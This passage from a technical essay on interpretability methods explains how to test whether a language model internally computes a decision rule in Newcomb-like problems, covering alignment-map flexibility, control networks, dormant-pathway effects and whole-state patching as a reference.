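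Most of the variables in these experiments are true or false, but D can take any value from −1 to 1. Copying a continuous value is no harder than copying a binary one. However, the act shows only whether D is above or below 1/M, so a model that predicts only acts wastes most of the information about D.

The high-level model can instead predict how strongly the network favours each act. In a common model of noisy choice, the log-odds of one-boxing are β(M × D − 1), where β measures how sharply the network responds to differences in expected utility. The experimenter estimates β from ordinary runs and uses it to predict the log-odds after each swap. If the base has M = 2, sources with D = 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 should give log-odds of −0.2β, 0.2β and 0.6β. Researchers already score swaps by degree in other tasks. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual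 Language Models* (2026), for example, measures how much a swap raises the probability of the source's answer relative to how much it lowers the probability of the base's answer.

The alternative to test is a coarse version of D that records only whether the probability is high or low. It would give at most two levels of log-odds for the three sources, rather than three evenly spaced ones. Sasaki and colleagues found similar coarseness when Qwen3-4B-Base compared lengths that were nearly equal. Two yes-or-no cues, which number was larger and which unit was larger, explained 76% of the variation in the model's preference, while the two lengths on a common scale explained less than 4%.

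The network's utilities are also unknown, because it may not value 10 units ten times as much as 1 unit. Since the prize's utility is multiplied by D, halving the utility and doubling D leaves the network's choices unchanged. The experimenter can separate the two by first estimating the network's utilities from plain gambles with stated odds, on which all the rules agree.

### Products that the network may never store

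The formula for expected utility contains the product M × D, but a network could compute an act directly from M and D without storing the product. A search for the product would then fail even though the network follows the rule. In that case, the model to test has M and D as its only intermediate variables, and it multiplies and compares in a single last step.

Testing for a stored product also requires varying the amount in the small box, which is always 1 unit in the running example. When that amount is fixed, the product alone determines the act, so swapping the product has the same effect as swapping the decision. If the small box instead holds s units, the chooser should one-box when M × D exceeds s. For example, the source might have M × D = 8 and s = 1, so the network one-boxes, while the base has s = 9. Swapping the source's product into the base should make the network take both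 boxes, since 8 is less than 9, while swapping in the source's decision would make it take one.

A network may also build up a quantity over several layers. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 small to add three numbers and tested a different high-level model for each stage of the sum. They could swap each number separately up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. Between those layers, the model for each partial sum matched the network some of the time, with no sharp change from one stage to the next.

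The total passed the swap test perfectly in every layer, including early ones where the network had not yet added anything. The swapped part had 256 dimensions spread over all the tokens, which was enough to carry everything that mattered to the answer. So a successful swap of M × D is weak evidence that the network has multiplied M by D. Better evidence would be a layer where the product still passes but equally thorough searches no longer find M or D on its own.

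### Two values or one difference

If a network calculates a separate expected utility for each act, the experimenter should be able to swap one without changing the other, as in the earlier example. If no directions allow this, the model to test has a single variable, M × D − s, which represents how much better one-boxing is than two-boxing.

The sign of that difference determines the act, so predictions about acts cannot distinguish the difference from the finished decision. The log-odds of the two acts can, because a larger difference should produce a stronger preference. Another option is to add a third act, such as declining both boxes for a fixed payment. The difference between the first two acts doesn't show whether either is better than the payment, so the network would need more than that one number. However, it might use a method for three acts that it doesn't use for two.

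The network may also compare the options one attribute at a time, without working out the total value of either. When Sasaki and colleagues used DAS on quantity comparisons, swapping the difference between the numbers or the difference between the units shifted the model's answers more effectively than swapping the two total quantities. In the corresponding causal model for decisions, one variable represents which prize is larger, another represents which is likelier, and the two are added with fixed weights. This causal model differs most clearly from expected utility when a change in probability should matter more because the prize is larger.

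### When the model reasons in writing

The network described so far reads a problem and chooses at once. Many language models write out their reasoning first, one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. D may be in the network's state, in the written text or in both. For example, the model might write "so the box is 90% likely to be full" and later read the number back.

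The high-level model therefore has to be unrolled, with a copy of its variables for every step. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) does this for networks that reason in hidden states instead of words: each state depends on the problem, the earlier states and chance, and the answer depends on the problem, all the states and chance. For written reasoning, the model also needs variables for the text. Let Dₜ be the value of D in the network's state at step t, and Tₜ the text it writes at that step:

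- Dₜ depends on the problem, the earlier text and the earlier values of D.
- Tₜ depends on Dₜ, the earlier text and chance.
- The act depends on the problem, all the text and all the values of D.

A swap of Dₜ can now reach the act directly, through later states, or indirectly, by changing what the model writes. Three experiments separate these routes:

| Change | Rest of the written reasoning | Route tested |
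|---|---|---|
| Swap D in the state | held fixed | through the states only |
| Swap D in the state | written anew by the model | through states and text together |
| Edit the value of D in the text | held fixed | from the edited text onwards |

Editing the text also changes the states that the network computes from it. To test whether the output follows the text or the states, researchers can edit the text but restore the states computed from the original. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) did this with a tiny two-layer network. In versions trained to keep their explanations consistent with their answers, the output followed the original states in 73% to 89% of cases when they were restored after the first layer, compared with 31% without that training.

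A model's written reasoning can affect its action much more than any internal state the experimenter manages to swap. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, found that transplanting reasoning from another decision redirected a model's action, while editing its activations had little effect. But the choice may also be fixed before the text reveals it. When the researchers interrupted the reasoning at many points and forced an immediate choice, the preferred action stopped changing about halfway through, typically 523 tokens before the model stated it. An experimenter who looks for D only just before the final answer could therefore be looking too late.

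The timing of a swap also matters in models that reason in hidden states. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026), swapping in an intermediate result from another input at the start of the reasoning changed the answer to that input's answer in 90% of cases. By the fifth of six reasoning steps, the same swap changed the answer this way in 0.5% of cases.

Written reasoning can also hold several copies of a variable. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) studied the carried digit in addition, an intermediate value that is always known. Probes could read the carry from the activations of Olmo-3-7B, but swapping it with Boundless DAS produced the right answer in only 12.5% of test pairs for the fully trained model and 1.6% for an earlier version. Preventing the model from looking back at the line that used the carry disrupted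 its answer no more than hiding a random line. Hiding both that line and the one before it, where the model had worked out the carry, disrupted the fully trained model's answer clearly more than hiding two random lines. If a model writes a credence in one sentence and repeats it in the next, the experimenter may have to change both.

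## Limits on the search, and control tests on known networks

A match between a network and a decision rule is evidence about the network only if the search could have failed, and it cannot fail if the alignment map is flexible enough. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be any invertible function, then under five assumptions every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves the task. This result does not apply to DAS, which allows only rotations. But the definition of a match does not require rotations, so the experimenter has to justify the restriction.

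### Why a free map always finds a match

The theorem covers swaps of one variable or several, in any combination. It assumes that:

- One could list all the possible inputs, even if the list never ended. Text meets this condition.
- No two inputs put a layer in the same state, so no layer loses information about the input.
- For every layer and every possible output, some state of the layer leads the rest of the network to produce that output.
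- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in an order that respects the algorithm, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Most of these conditions are mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that, if we ignore rounding, transformers, the type of network behind most language models, almost certainly meet the second condition before training. The third can fail in theory, because some language models have words they can never output, but such words seem to be rare in practice.

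The running example shows how the proof works. Suppose a network follows the conditional rule in all twelve problems, and we want to "find" D in one of its layers, whatever that layer actually does. The problems, numbered 1 to 12, put the layer in twelve different states. We define the map so that each state becomes a list of coordinates that all identify its problem. For example, every coordinate for problem 7 identifies problem 7. We then call one coordinate "D" and read its value by looking up the D of the problem it identifies.

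Swapping this coordinate from problem 4 into problem 7 gives a list with a 4 in one place and 7s everywhere else. No problem produces that list, so we may still choose which state of the layer it stands for. If the algorithm predicts one-boxing for the D of problem 4 and the M of problem 7, we choose a state that makes the later layers output one-boxing, and otherwise one that makes them output two-boxing. The third assumption guarantees that such states exist, and there are enough of them to give each combination a different one, which keeps the map invertible.

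The network now acts as the algorithm predicts after every swap, because we used the algorithm to build the map. The map, not the network, multiplies M by D. To do this, the map must be able to treat each combination of coordinates separately. A linear map cannot, because its values on a few states determine its values on all their linear combinations.

### Matches in untrained networks

The proof shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps by gradient descent, as in DAS, but replaced the rotation with a reversible neural network. Such a network can be run backwards exactly, so it is invertible, and adding layers makes it more flexible.

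The first experiments used the hierarchical equality task and a network with three layers of 16 neurons. With linear maps, the match with the algorithm that checks both pairs fell substantially in the third layer, as in the original DAS experiments. With a ten-layer reversible network as the map, the match was almost perfect in every layer. So whether the comparisons seemed easier to find in early layers depended on the type of map. The most complex maps also reached an IIA of over 80% on untrained networks with random weights.

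Sutter and colleagues got more striking results with language models, which they tested on indirect object identification. In this task, a model has to complete text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the other person's name. The algorithm they tested has one intermediate variable, which records whether the second sentence starts with the first or the second of the two names. The models had 31 million to 410 million parameters and came from Pythia, a family of open language models with saved versions from throughout training. With a flexible map, the algorithm perfectly matched the randomly initialised models of every size.

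A model with random weights cannot do the task, so it violates the fifth assumption and the theorem does not predict this result. The map must have supplied the ability that the model lacked. Swaps between identical inputs avoid this problem because, under any invertible map, they leave the network's activations unchanged and it gives its ordinary output. A random sample of pairs contains few such swaps, so an experimenter should report the network's ordinary accuracy next to its IIA.

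For the algorithm that stores the first object's identity in the equality task, IIA stayed near 50% with every type of map. Further experiments suggested that the network's states did contain this identity, but that the reversible networks used as maps were too small to use it. A limited search can therefore still separate two hypotheses, but the difference may come from the map's capacity rather than from how the network works.

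### What this means for decision rules

If the map is unrestricted, every decision rule that fits a network's choices also fits its internals. This matters more when more rules fit the choices, and usually many do.

When M = 1, the network that follows the conditional rule takes both boxes whether D is 0 or 0.8, so its choices in the six small-prize problems don't show which value it uses. An algorithm could use either value in each of these six problems and still make all twelve choices correctly. That gives 2⁶ = 64 algorithms, only one of which is the conditional rule. Another ignores every dependence unless the prize is large.

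Swaps can distinguish these algorithms if the swapped part really holds D. A rival that has the wrong D for one small-prize problem predicts the wrong act whenever that problem is the source and the base has M = 10, which gives six wrong predictions out of 144 for each such problem. With a free map, these differences disappear and all 64 algorithms score 100%.

The conditional and interventional rules recommend different acts in two of the twelve problems, so the theorem does not allow both to match the same network on the full set, though it does on the other ten. It also allows updateless evidential theory and functional theory to match the same network wherever they agree, and they agree on nearly all problems. The Pythia results suggest that even a disagreement about acts gives limited protection against false matches, because a flexible map can score well on a network whose own answers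 are wrong.

### Ways to limit the map

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem but see a benefit in it. The proof shows how to control a network through the variables of any algorithm for its task, and how to change one variable without changing the others. On the view of causal explanation they adopt, this kind of control is the hallmark of a good explanation. The method is useful for controlling the network, but it doesn't help decide which rule the network follows, because it works equally well for all 64 algorithms.

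#### Linear maps

The most common restriction is to allow only linear maps. The Pythia experiments offer some support for it, because linear maps gave information about the model that more flexible maps did not. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at about training step 3,000, yet an eight-layer reversible map gave a nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before training. With linear maps, IIA rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

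Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they cannot turn the intuition into a formal argument. They also note that the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so they too may have learned part of the task.

Restricting the search to linear maps can also miss a variable that the network represents. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small recurrent networks that learned to repeat a sequence of symbols. These networks use a vector's direction to store a symbol's identity and the vector's order of magnitude to store the symbol's position. A network that stored D and M in this way could follow the conditional rule and still fail a linear test. As of 2025, Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no pretrained large language model that represented a causal variable non-linearly, so linear maps are a reasonable starting point for such models.

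#### New inputs

A map that has effectively memorised the right answers should fail on inputs it has not seen. Sutter and colleagues checked this by training the map on one set of names and testing it on another, and IIA was low. But in their main experiments, the maps generalised to new test examples, even on untrained models. Whether a generalisation test is demanding enough therefore depends on how the new inputs differ from the training inputs.

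Geiger, Harding and Icard want explanations to predict behaviour on new inputs, and they see this as a possible reason to prefer linear maps. They cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who used linear maps to locate variables and found that these variables helped predict a model's behaviour on altered versions of a task. For example, one altered version of the price task described earlier changes the currency.

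Held-out values of q are a demanding test for a decision rule. Suppose the experimenter fits the map only on problems with q = 0.5 and q = 0.9. Under the conditional rule, a problem with q = 0.7 has a D of 0.4. Swapping that D into bases with M = 2 and M = 3 should lead to two-boxing in the first base, where M × D is 0.8, and one-boxing in the second, where it is 1.2. A map that only sorts problems into "high D" and "low D" will get at least one of these wrong.

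#### Accuracy against complexity

An experimenter could also try maps of increasing complexity and report the IIA for each. In the 410-million-parameter model, reversible maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later in training. A trained network may therefore need a much simpler map than an untrained one, even if both reach 100% with a complex enough map.

It is hard to decide how much complexity a given level of accuracy justifies. Researchers who use probes faced the same problem, since a complex probe can memorise a variable that the network does not use. They proposed several remedies, such as measuring how well a probe can learn arbitrary labels, but according to Sutter and colleagues they never settled the matter. For decision rules, the curve of accuracy against complexity is most useful for comparing one rule with another. If the conditional rule reaches 95% accuracy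 with a linear map and the interventional rule needs eight non-linear layers to do the same, the conditional rule is better supported, even without an agreed way to weigh accuracy against complexity.

#### Changes that keep the variables separate

Some non-linear changes of coordinates preserve constructive abstractions. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) start from a network whose coordinates are already divided into blocks, one for each high-level variable. They show that every constructive abstraction built on those blocks is preserved by any invertible change within each block, however non-linear, followed by any reordering of coordinates that keeps track of which block each belongs to. Any change that mixes blocks destroys at least one such abstraction, though it may preserve others.

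The counterexample has two variables, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. The new coordinates are y₁, which is 1 if x₁ and x₂ differ and 0 if they are equal, and y₂ = x₂. This change loses no information, but the intervention that sets x₁ to 0 now sets y₁ to the value of y₂ instead of to a constant.

In the earlier case of a layer that holds M and the product M × D, dividing the product by M to obtain D mixes the two blocks, so it falls outside the safe class. Replacing D with its cube would be safe, because it uses only D. An experimenter who has found a block for D can therefore ignore how the network scales or bends D inside it. But the result does not help to find the block, since Zaghw and colleagues take both the blocks and the abstraction as given. They illustrate the result with small networks trained on artificial data. Only four of the ten networks meant to receive transferred edits reconstructed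 the data well enough to be included.

### Several algorithms can fit even under strict limits

Restricting the map does not guarantee a unique answer. According to Sutter and colleagues' summary of *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025), several algorithms can match the same network, and one algorithm can match different parts of it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) adds that exhaustive searches of toy models find many incompatible explanations, including for random networks, and that many remain after the researcher keeps only the smallest faithful circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's components that is enough to reproduce some behaviour. The theorem about free maps cannot explain these multiple explanations, so better limits on the map would not remove them.

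The paper's title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers scanned the brain of a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people. The usual statistics found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The paper distinguishes two reasons why a network might have several explanations. If the class of permitted explanations is too broad for the evidence, narrowing it helps. If the network contains several mechanisms that are each enough to produce the behaviour, the experimenter needs more varied interventions.

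A network might, for example, calculate M × D in one part and recognise familiar stories in another, with both parts selecting the same act for every story in its training data. A test that uses only those stories could support either account of how the network chooses. Swapping D from a familiar story into an unfamiliar one, or changing the prize within a familiar story, would make the two parts select different acts.

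Two incompatible hypotheses can both have a high IIA, so the experimenter should report every rival that passes. If the conditional rule and two heuristics all pass, the experimenter can conclude only that the network follows one of the three or something else that no one has tested.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want researchers to state the assumptions that connect such a score to a causal claim. They propose that every paper making a causal claim include a numbered list of its assumptions, giving for each a test or possible counterevidence and explaining how the conclusions would change if it failed. None of the ten papers they checked had such a section, though six discussed some assumptions. None of a further 30 appeared to have one either, but the coders read only the abstracts and basic details of those papers, not the main text. The case for the proposal rests more on its logic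 than on these counts. Lin and Liu note that the optimiser can learn a spurious alignment that produces a high IIA, and that IIA does not test for this.

For the running example, the list would include the assumptions that the network understood the stated link, that D is linear at the chosen place, and that no untested heuristic makes the same predictions. The comprehension questions address the first assumption, and controls can address much of the rest.

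### Untrained networks as a negative control

The simplest control is to apply the whole procedure to a network with the same architecture and random weights. The experimenter has to repeat the search for the best place and train new maps, because the control measures how well the search can do on a network that hasn't learned the rule. If the untrained network scores about as well as the trained one, the trained network's score is no evidence that it follows the rule.

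*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats the comparison with randomised networks as a statistical test. The experimenter repeats the procedure on B randomised networks and counts how many score at least as high as the real one. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so a p-value below 0.05 requires at least 20 randomised networks. The score should come from the balanced separating pairs.

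An untrained language model is an easy opponent because it cannot read. A trained model that understands the story and then applies a crude heuristic would beat it comfortably. Other controls remove less:

- The experimenter can randomise only one group of layers, which shows whether the result depends on what those layers learned.
- An earlier version of the same model, saved before it learned to make these choices, can show whether the match was already there.
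- The experimenter can scramble the hypothesis instead of the network, by giving the small-prize problems arbitrary values of D, as in the 64 algorithms above. If the search fits the scrambled rules as well as the real one, it is too flexible.

The last control suits decision rules especially well because every scrambled rule produces the same twelve choices as the real one. It also requires no other network.

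### Networks trained to follow a known rule

A negative control cannot show that the search would find D if D were there. For that, the experimenter needs a network that is known to use D. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, introduced a way to make one, called interchange intervention training. DAS leaves the network alone and adjusts the map. Interchange intervention training does the reverse. The experimenter decides in advance which neurons should hold a variable V and trains the network's weights until swaps of those neurons have the right effect. The loss is

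Σ Loss(algorithm's output after the swap, network's output after the swap),

summed over all pairs of a base and a source. The algorithm's swap replaces V, and the network's swap replaces the neurons assigned to V. If the loss is zero, the algorithm with V as its only intermediate variable is a causal abstraction of the network. The converse is false, because a network can give the right answer after every swap without being fully confident in it.

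Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a tiny network that should output True only if both inputs are 1. Its first neuron holds 0.45 times the first input plus 0.05 times the second. Its second neuron holds 0.05 times the first input plus 0.5 times the second. The network outputs True if the two neurons sum to more than 1, which gives the right answer for all four pairs of inputs.

The algorithm has one variable for each input, aligned with the corresponding neuron. A swap of the first neuron should give True whenever the source's first input and the base's second input are both 1. There are four such pairs:

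| Source | Base | Sum after the swap | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0.50 + 0.55 = 1.05 | True |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.00 | False |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 0.45 + 0.55 = 1.00 | False |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.45 + 0.50 = 0.95 | False |

Three of the four outputs are wrong, because each neuron relies on a small contribution from the other input. Swaps of the second neuron also produce three errors, for a total of 6 errors in 32 swaps, or an IIA of 81.25%, even though the network makes no errors without swaps. After a single training step on the last pair in the table, the first weight rises from 0.45 to about 0.50 and the other parameters shift slightly. IIA becomes 100%, while the network's ordinary answers stay the same.

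To build controls for a decision test, the experimenter would train one network on each rule, with swaps of D alone, of M alone and of both together. Training with swaps of D alone would leave M unchecked. A colleague who does not know which neurons hold D, or which rule each network follows, would then run the search. On the separating pairs, the right rule should score close to 100% and the wrong ones close to 0%.

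These networks are probably more neatly organized than one that learned to make choices by training on ordinary text, because the experimenter chose where they store each variable. Success on them therefore shows only that the search works in favourable conditions, though failure would be a serious problem for it. The experimenter can make the control test harder by training the network to store D in directions spread over many neurons.

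Researchers can also write a network's weights by hand. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) built six transformers, each using a different known algorithm to check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sort the list and the other two count. They then made 100 variants of each network, with different architectures and weights but the same algorithm. All 600 variants were right at least 96% of the time.

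Sun and Toneva used these networks to test a method for detecting whether two networks share an algorithm without identifying the algorithm. The method checks whether one network's internal states resemble another network's as closely as they resemble those of its own variants. A score near 1 suggests a shared algorithm. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs of networks using different algorithms from the four for sorting averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting and one counting network averaged 0.01. The same method could be used to compare a network that makes choices with control networks for each decision rule. The results were less clean for ordinary language models, where some pairs from families thought to use different circuits had raised scores that Sun and Toneva could not explain.

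### Agents trained on Newcomb-like tasks

Checking whether the test wrongly detects a rule in a network that only makes good choices requires networks that were not trained to hold D, such as small agents that learn by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies such agents in environments that respond to the agent's policy. The agents estimate the average reward of each act and favour the act with the highest estimate. The paper proves that such an agent can settle on a policy only if the policy's acts are the best available given that the agent follows it.

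In Newcomb's problem, this rules out one-boxing if the predictor knows the agent's policy but not its individual choices. An agent that nearly always takes one box nearly always gets the million. On the rare occasions when it takes both, it gets the million and the thousand, so it learns that two-boxing pays more. As it shifts to two-boxing, the predictor stops putting the million in the box, but taking both boxes still pays $1,000 more than taking one.

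If the contents instead track each individual choice, as in the running example, one-boxing earns M × q on average and two-boxing earns M × (1 − q) + 1. These are the expected utilities that the conditional rule assigns, so with M = 10 and q = 0.9 the agent learns to one-box. The same learning method can therefore produce choices that fit either the conditional or the interventional rule, depending on what the predictor responds to.

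The simplest agent of this type stores a table with two averages for each problem. It has no credence about the box and no D. An experimenter can build the table into a small network and run the search on it. Swapping one of the stored averages should change the agent's choice as the algorithm with two expected utilities predicts. If the search also finds a D, that D must come from the map. A larger agent that receives M, q and the link as inputs might learn to calculate D, but nobody would know in advance whether it had, so it is a less useful control.

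### Results that would discredit the test

The experimenter should decide what would count as failing a control test before testing the network of interest, since a bad control result is easy to explain away afterwards.

| Control | What the network contains | Result that would discredit the test |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | no decision rule | IIA close to the trained network's on separating pairs |
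| Scrambled values of D | the network of interest, unchanged | scrambled rules score as well as the real one |
| Trained to follow the conditional rule | D = 2q − 1 for every link | the search misses D, or another rule scores as high |
| Trained to follow the interventional rule | D = 0 unless the link is causal | the conditional rule passes |
| Table of average rewards | correct choices but no D | the search finds D |

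If the search misses D in a network trained to implement it, failing to find D in another network is little evidence that D is absent, though a match there may still be sound. If the search finds D in an untrained network or a table of averages, its matches are not evidence of a rule until the experimenter restricts the map and reruns the controls.

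## Checking that an effect comes from the network and not from the intervention

A swap can make a network choose as a decision rule predicts even though the network never chooses that way on its own. This can happen with a single learned direction, not only with a map flexible enough to fit anything.

### How a swap can create a false credence

Suppose a network follows the interventional rule. One layer contains a q-neuron, which holds 2q − 1 as soon as the network has read q, and a D-neuron, which holds D. Later layers use the D-neuron's value but not the q-neuron's. M is stored elsewhere. In every common-cause or same-function problem, the D-neuron holds 0, whatever q is.

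An experimenter tests the conditional rule on this network. The base is a common-cause problem with M = 10 and q = 0.5, which puts the two neurons at (0, 0). The source is the same problem with q = 0.9, which puts them at (0.8, 0). The conditional rule predicts one-boxing after the swap. Copying either neuron alone leaves the network taking both boxes, because the D-neuron is 0 in both runs and the rest of the network doesn't use the q-neuron.

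But if the experimenter swaps along the direction halfway between the two neurons, the result changes. The runs differ along that direction because of the q-neuron, and the swap spreads the difference equally over both neurons. The new state is (0.4, 0.4), so the D-neuron holds 0.4, M × D is 4, and the network takes one box.

With this direction, the network matches the conditional rule on 136 of the 144 swaps (94%), including 16 of the 24 pairs that separate the conditional rule from the interventional one. When only the D-neuron is swapped, it matches on 83% of all swaps and on none of those 24 pairs. In the eight failures, the base and the source put the two neurons in the same state, so the swap changes nothing and the network makes its ordinary choice. DAS could easily find such a direction, since it searches for any direction that produces the predicted acts.

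Whole-state patching exposes the problem. Copying both neurons gives (0.8, 0), which leaves D at 0, so the network still takes both boxes. Testing more finely spaced prizes can also expose it. With M = 2, the conditional rule predicts one-boxing, but the swap gives a D of 0.4, which is too small to make the network one-box. Finer spacing would not help on this pair if the q-neuron's scale were doubled, because the swap would then set D to exactly 0.8.

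### The dispute over dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described this mechanism and found it in real models. They call a direction disconnected if it varies with the input but has no effect downstream, like the q-neuron. They call it dormant if it could change the output but does not vary across the inputs, like the D-neuron in common-cause problems. In a swap along a mixture of the two, the variation in the disconnected direction activates the dormant one.

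Their main test used GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, the name-completion task described earlier. They trained DAS to find a single direction for the order of the names. They searched both an MLP block, which is a group of neurons that processes each token separately, and the residual stream, the running state to which every block adds its output. Earlier work had suggested that this MLP block contributes little to the task. The table shows the percentage by which each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name, measured in log-odds, and how often the swap changed the answer. A reduction above 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name.

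| What the swap replaced | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP block | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

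Intervening on one direction in the MLP block has a sizeable effect, while intervening on the whole block has a slight opposite effect. Makelov and colleagues still found an effective direction after replacing the block's weights with random numbers, so finding one is weak evidence of what the block learned. They recommend searching in the residual stream, through which all information at a token must pass, and checking more than a learned direction's effect on the output.

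Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Part of their argument uses a three-neuron network from Makelov and colleagues' paper. An input x sets the neurons to (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second neuron plus the third. The third neuron carries the signal, since copying it from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. But if the part of that direction that has no effect on the output is removed first, the output rises only to 1.8, an increase 20% as large. So even the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful fails this test.

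Wu and colleagues also interpret the MLP result differently. The search seems to them to have failed, because the direction it found changes only 4.2% of answers in a model that gets 91.6% right. They point out that the log-odds measure can exaggerate small effects, since a fall in the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a reduction of about 50%. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components usually contribute to the same task, and that three like this one would change the answer. Wu and colleagues also object to a further experiment, on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. They argue that such a direction fits a trivial algorithm, "return the source's answer", and would probably fail on other facts.

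If better experiments confirmed such effects, Wu and colleagues would treat them as evidence of latent causal structure. Makelov and colleagues accept that the block might contain two real signals that cancel, but they think this unlikely because their argument implies that nearly every MLP block between two communicating components would have to contain such a pair.

For decision rules, the claim being tested matters more than the label. If an intervention can make a network weigh evidence from its own act, the network has a latent capacity to follow the conditional rule. But the claim that it chooses by that rule is about its ordinary choices, so the swap has to reproduce an effect that also occurs without intervention. Removing the disconnected part is too strict a test of this, as the three-neuron network shows. Comparing the swap with whole-state patching is a better guide.

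### Whole-state patching as a reference

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, made this comparison on a large scale. They started from published results on CausalGym, a benchmark that ranks methods for locating grammatical features, where DAS typically scores two to three times as high as whole-state patching. This is odd because DAS patches only part of the state. If a higher score meant a better-located variable, that part would be contributing more than the whole state.

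The explanation is geometric. Let Δ be the difference between the source's state and the base's, and let w be the gradient of the output, which gives the direction of change that raises the output fastest. To first order, which means ignoring curvature, copying the whole state changes the output by w·Δ. Copying only the component along a direction d of length 1 changes it by

(w·d) × (d·Δ).

If we split the state into perpendicular directions, their effects add up to w·Δ. The effect of one direction can therefore exceed this total only if the other directions together move the output the opposite way.

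If Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), swapping the whole state has an effect of 1. Swapping only along the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.207, and swapping only along the direction perpendicular to that one has an effect of −0.207. The halfway swap has a larger effect than the whole swap because it changes the second coordinate, which is the same in both runs. If w is (0, 1) instead, swapping the whole state has no effect, but swapping along the halfway direction has an effect of 0.5, as with the q-neuron and the D-neuron.

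When all pairs share one direction w, the largest possible effect of a single direction, relative to the whole state, is

½ × (1 + 1/cos θ),

where θ is the angle between w and the average change in the state. For an angle of 45 degrees this gives 1.207. In tasks with two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7 degrees just before the output, for which the formula gives about 3.3.

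#### How large the excess is

The experiments used 90 tasks on grammar, sentiment, facts and names, and fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. For each task, T is the measured change in the log-odds of the two answers when the source replaces the whole input. Patching the final layer's whole state at the last token changes the log-odds by exactly T, because the output depends only on that state.

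With its usual training loss, DAS exceeded T at that place in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model. The median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times T, depending on the model. Tanyel and Ayvaz then changed only the objective, training DAS from the same random directions to minimise the squared distance between its effect and T. Its effect then differed from T by a median of 3.0%. Most of the excess therefore comes from the usual loss, −log P(a*), which keeps rewarding a stronger push after the answer has changed.

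Elsewhere in the network, a single place usually carries only part of T, so the reference is the effect of whole-state patching at that place. In the six smallest models, DAS significantly exceeded this reference at 16,489 of 18,221 places, with a median excess of 0.14 T. At 4,300 places, DAS changed the output although whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, even in combination with another part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 0.04 T, but about a tenth were above 0.43 T. Setting the objective's target to the place's own whole-state effect removed most of the excess. Setting it to T did not help, because T is too large a target for one place.

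Much of the excess came through attention, through which a token's state draws on those of earlier tokens. A learned direction can make the last token attend to the altered position more than it normally would. Holding attention at its values from the base run removed 58% of the total excess but kept 90% of the total effect of whole-state patching. In one film review, copying the whole state at the verb "cherished" changed the answer by 0.09 T, while the learned direction changed it by 0.86 T. With attention held fixed, the learned direction's effect fell to 0.09 T.

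IIA can miss all this because it records only which answer the network gives the higher probability. At 322 of the places with a significant excess, DAS and whole-state patching both scored 100%. IIA could also miss an excess when M = 10. If D rises from 0 to 0.8, the log-odds of one-boxing should rise by 8β, where β is the network's sensitivity to expected utility. A swap with twice that effect would make the network act as if D were 1.6, which is impossible because D is a difference between two probabilities and can't exceed 1. The network would still one-box, so IIA would count the swap as correct.

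#### The reporting check

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps for anyone who reports the effect of a learned direction:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same place, either alone or as its added contribution when patched with one other region of the layer, whichever is larger.
2. Divide the learned effect by that reference. If the ratio is reliably above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective.
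3. If the reference is not reliably above zero, do not treat the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the place.

In every case, they would also repeat the swap with attention held fixed.

In a decision problem, swapping D should combine the source's D with the base's M, rather than produce the source's own answer as in the earlier tasks. If M is in the same state, patching the whole state copies M too and gives the wrong reference. The experimenter should therefore calculate the reference on pairs that have the same story, prize and link and differ only in q. The experimenter can then test the learned direction on pairs with different prizes to see whether it holds D or the finished decision.

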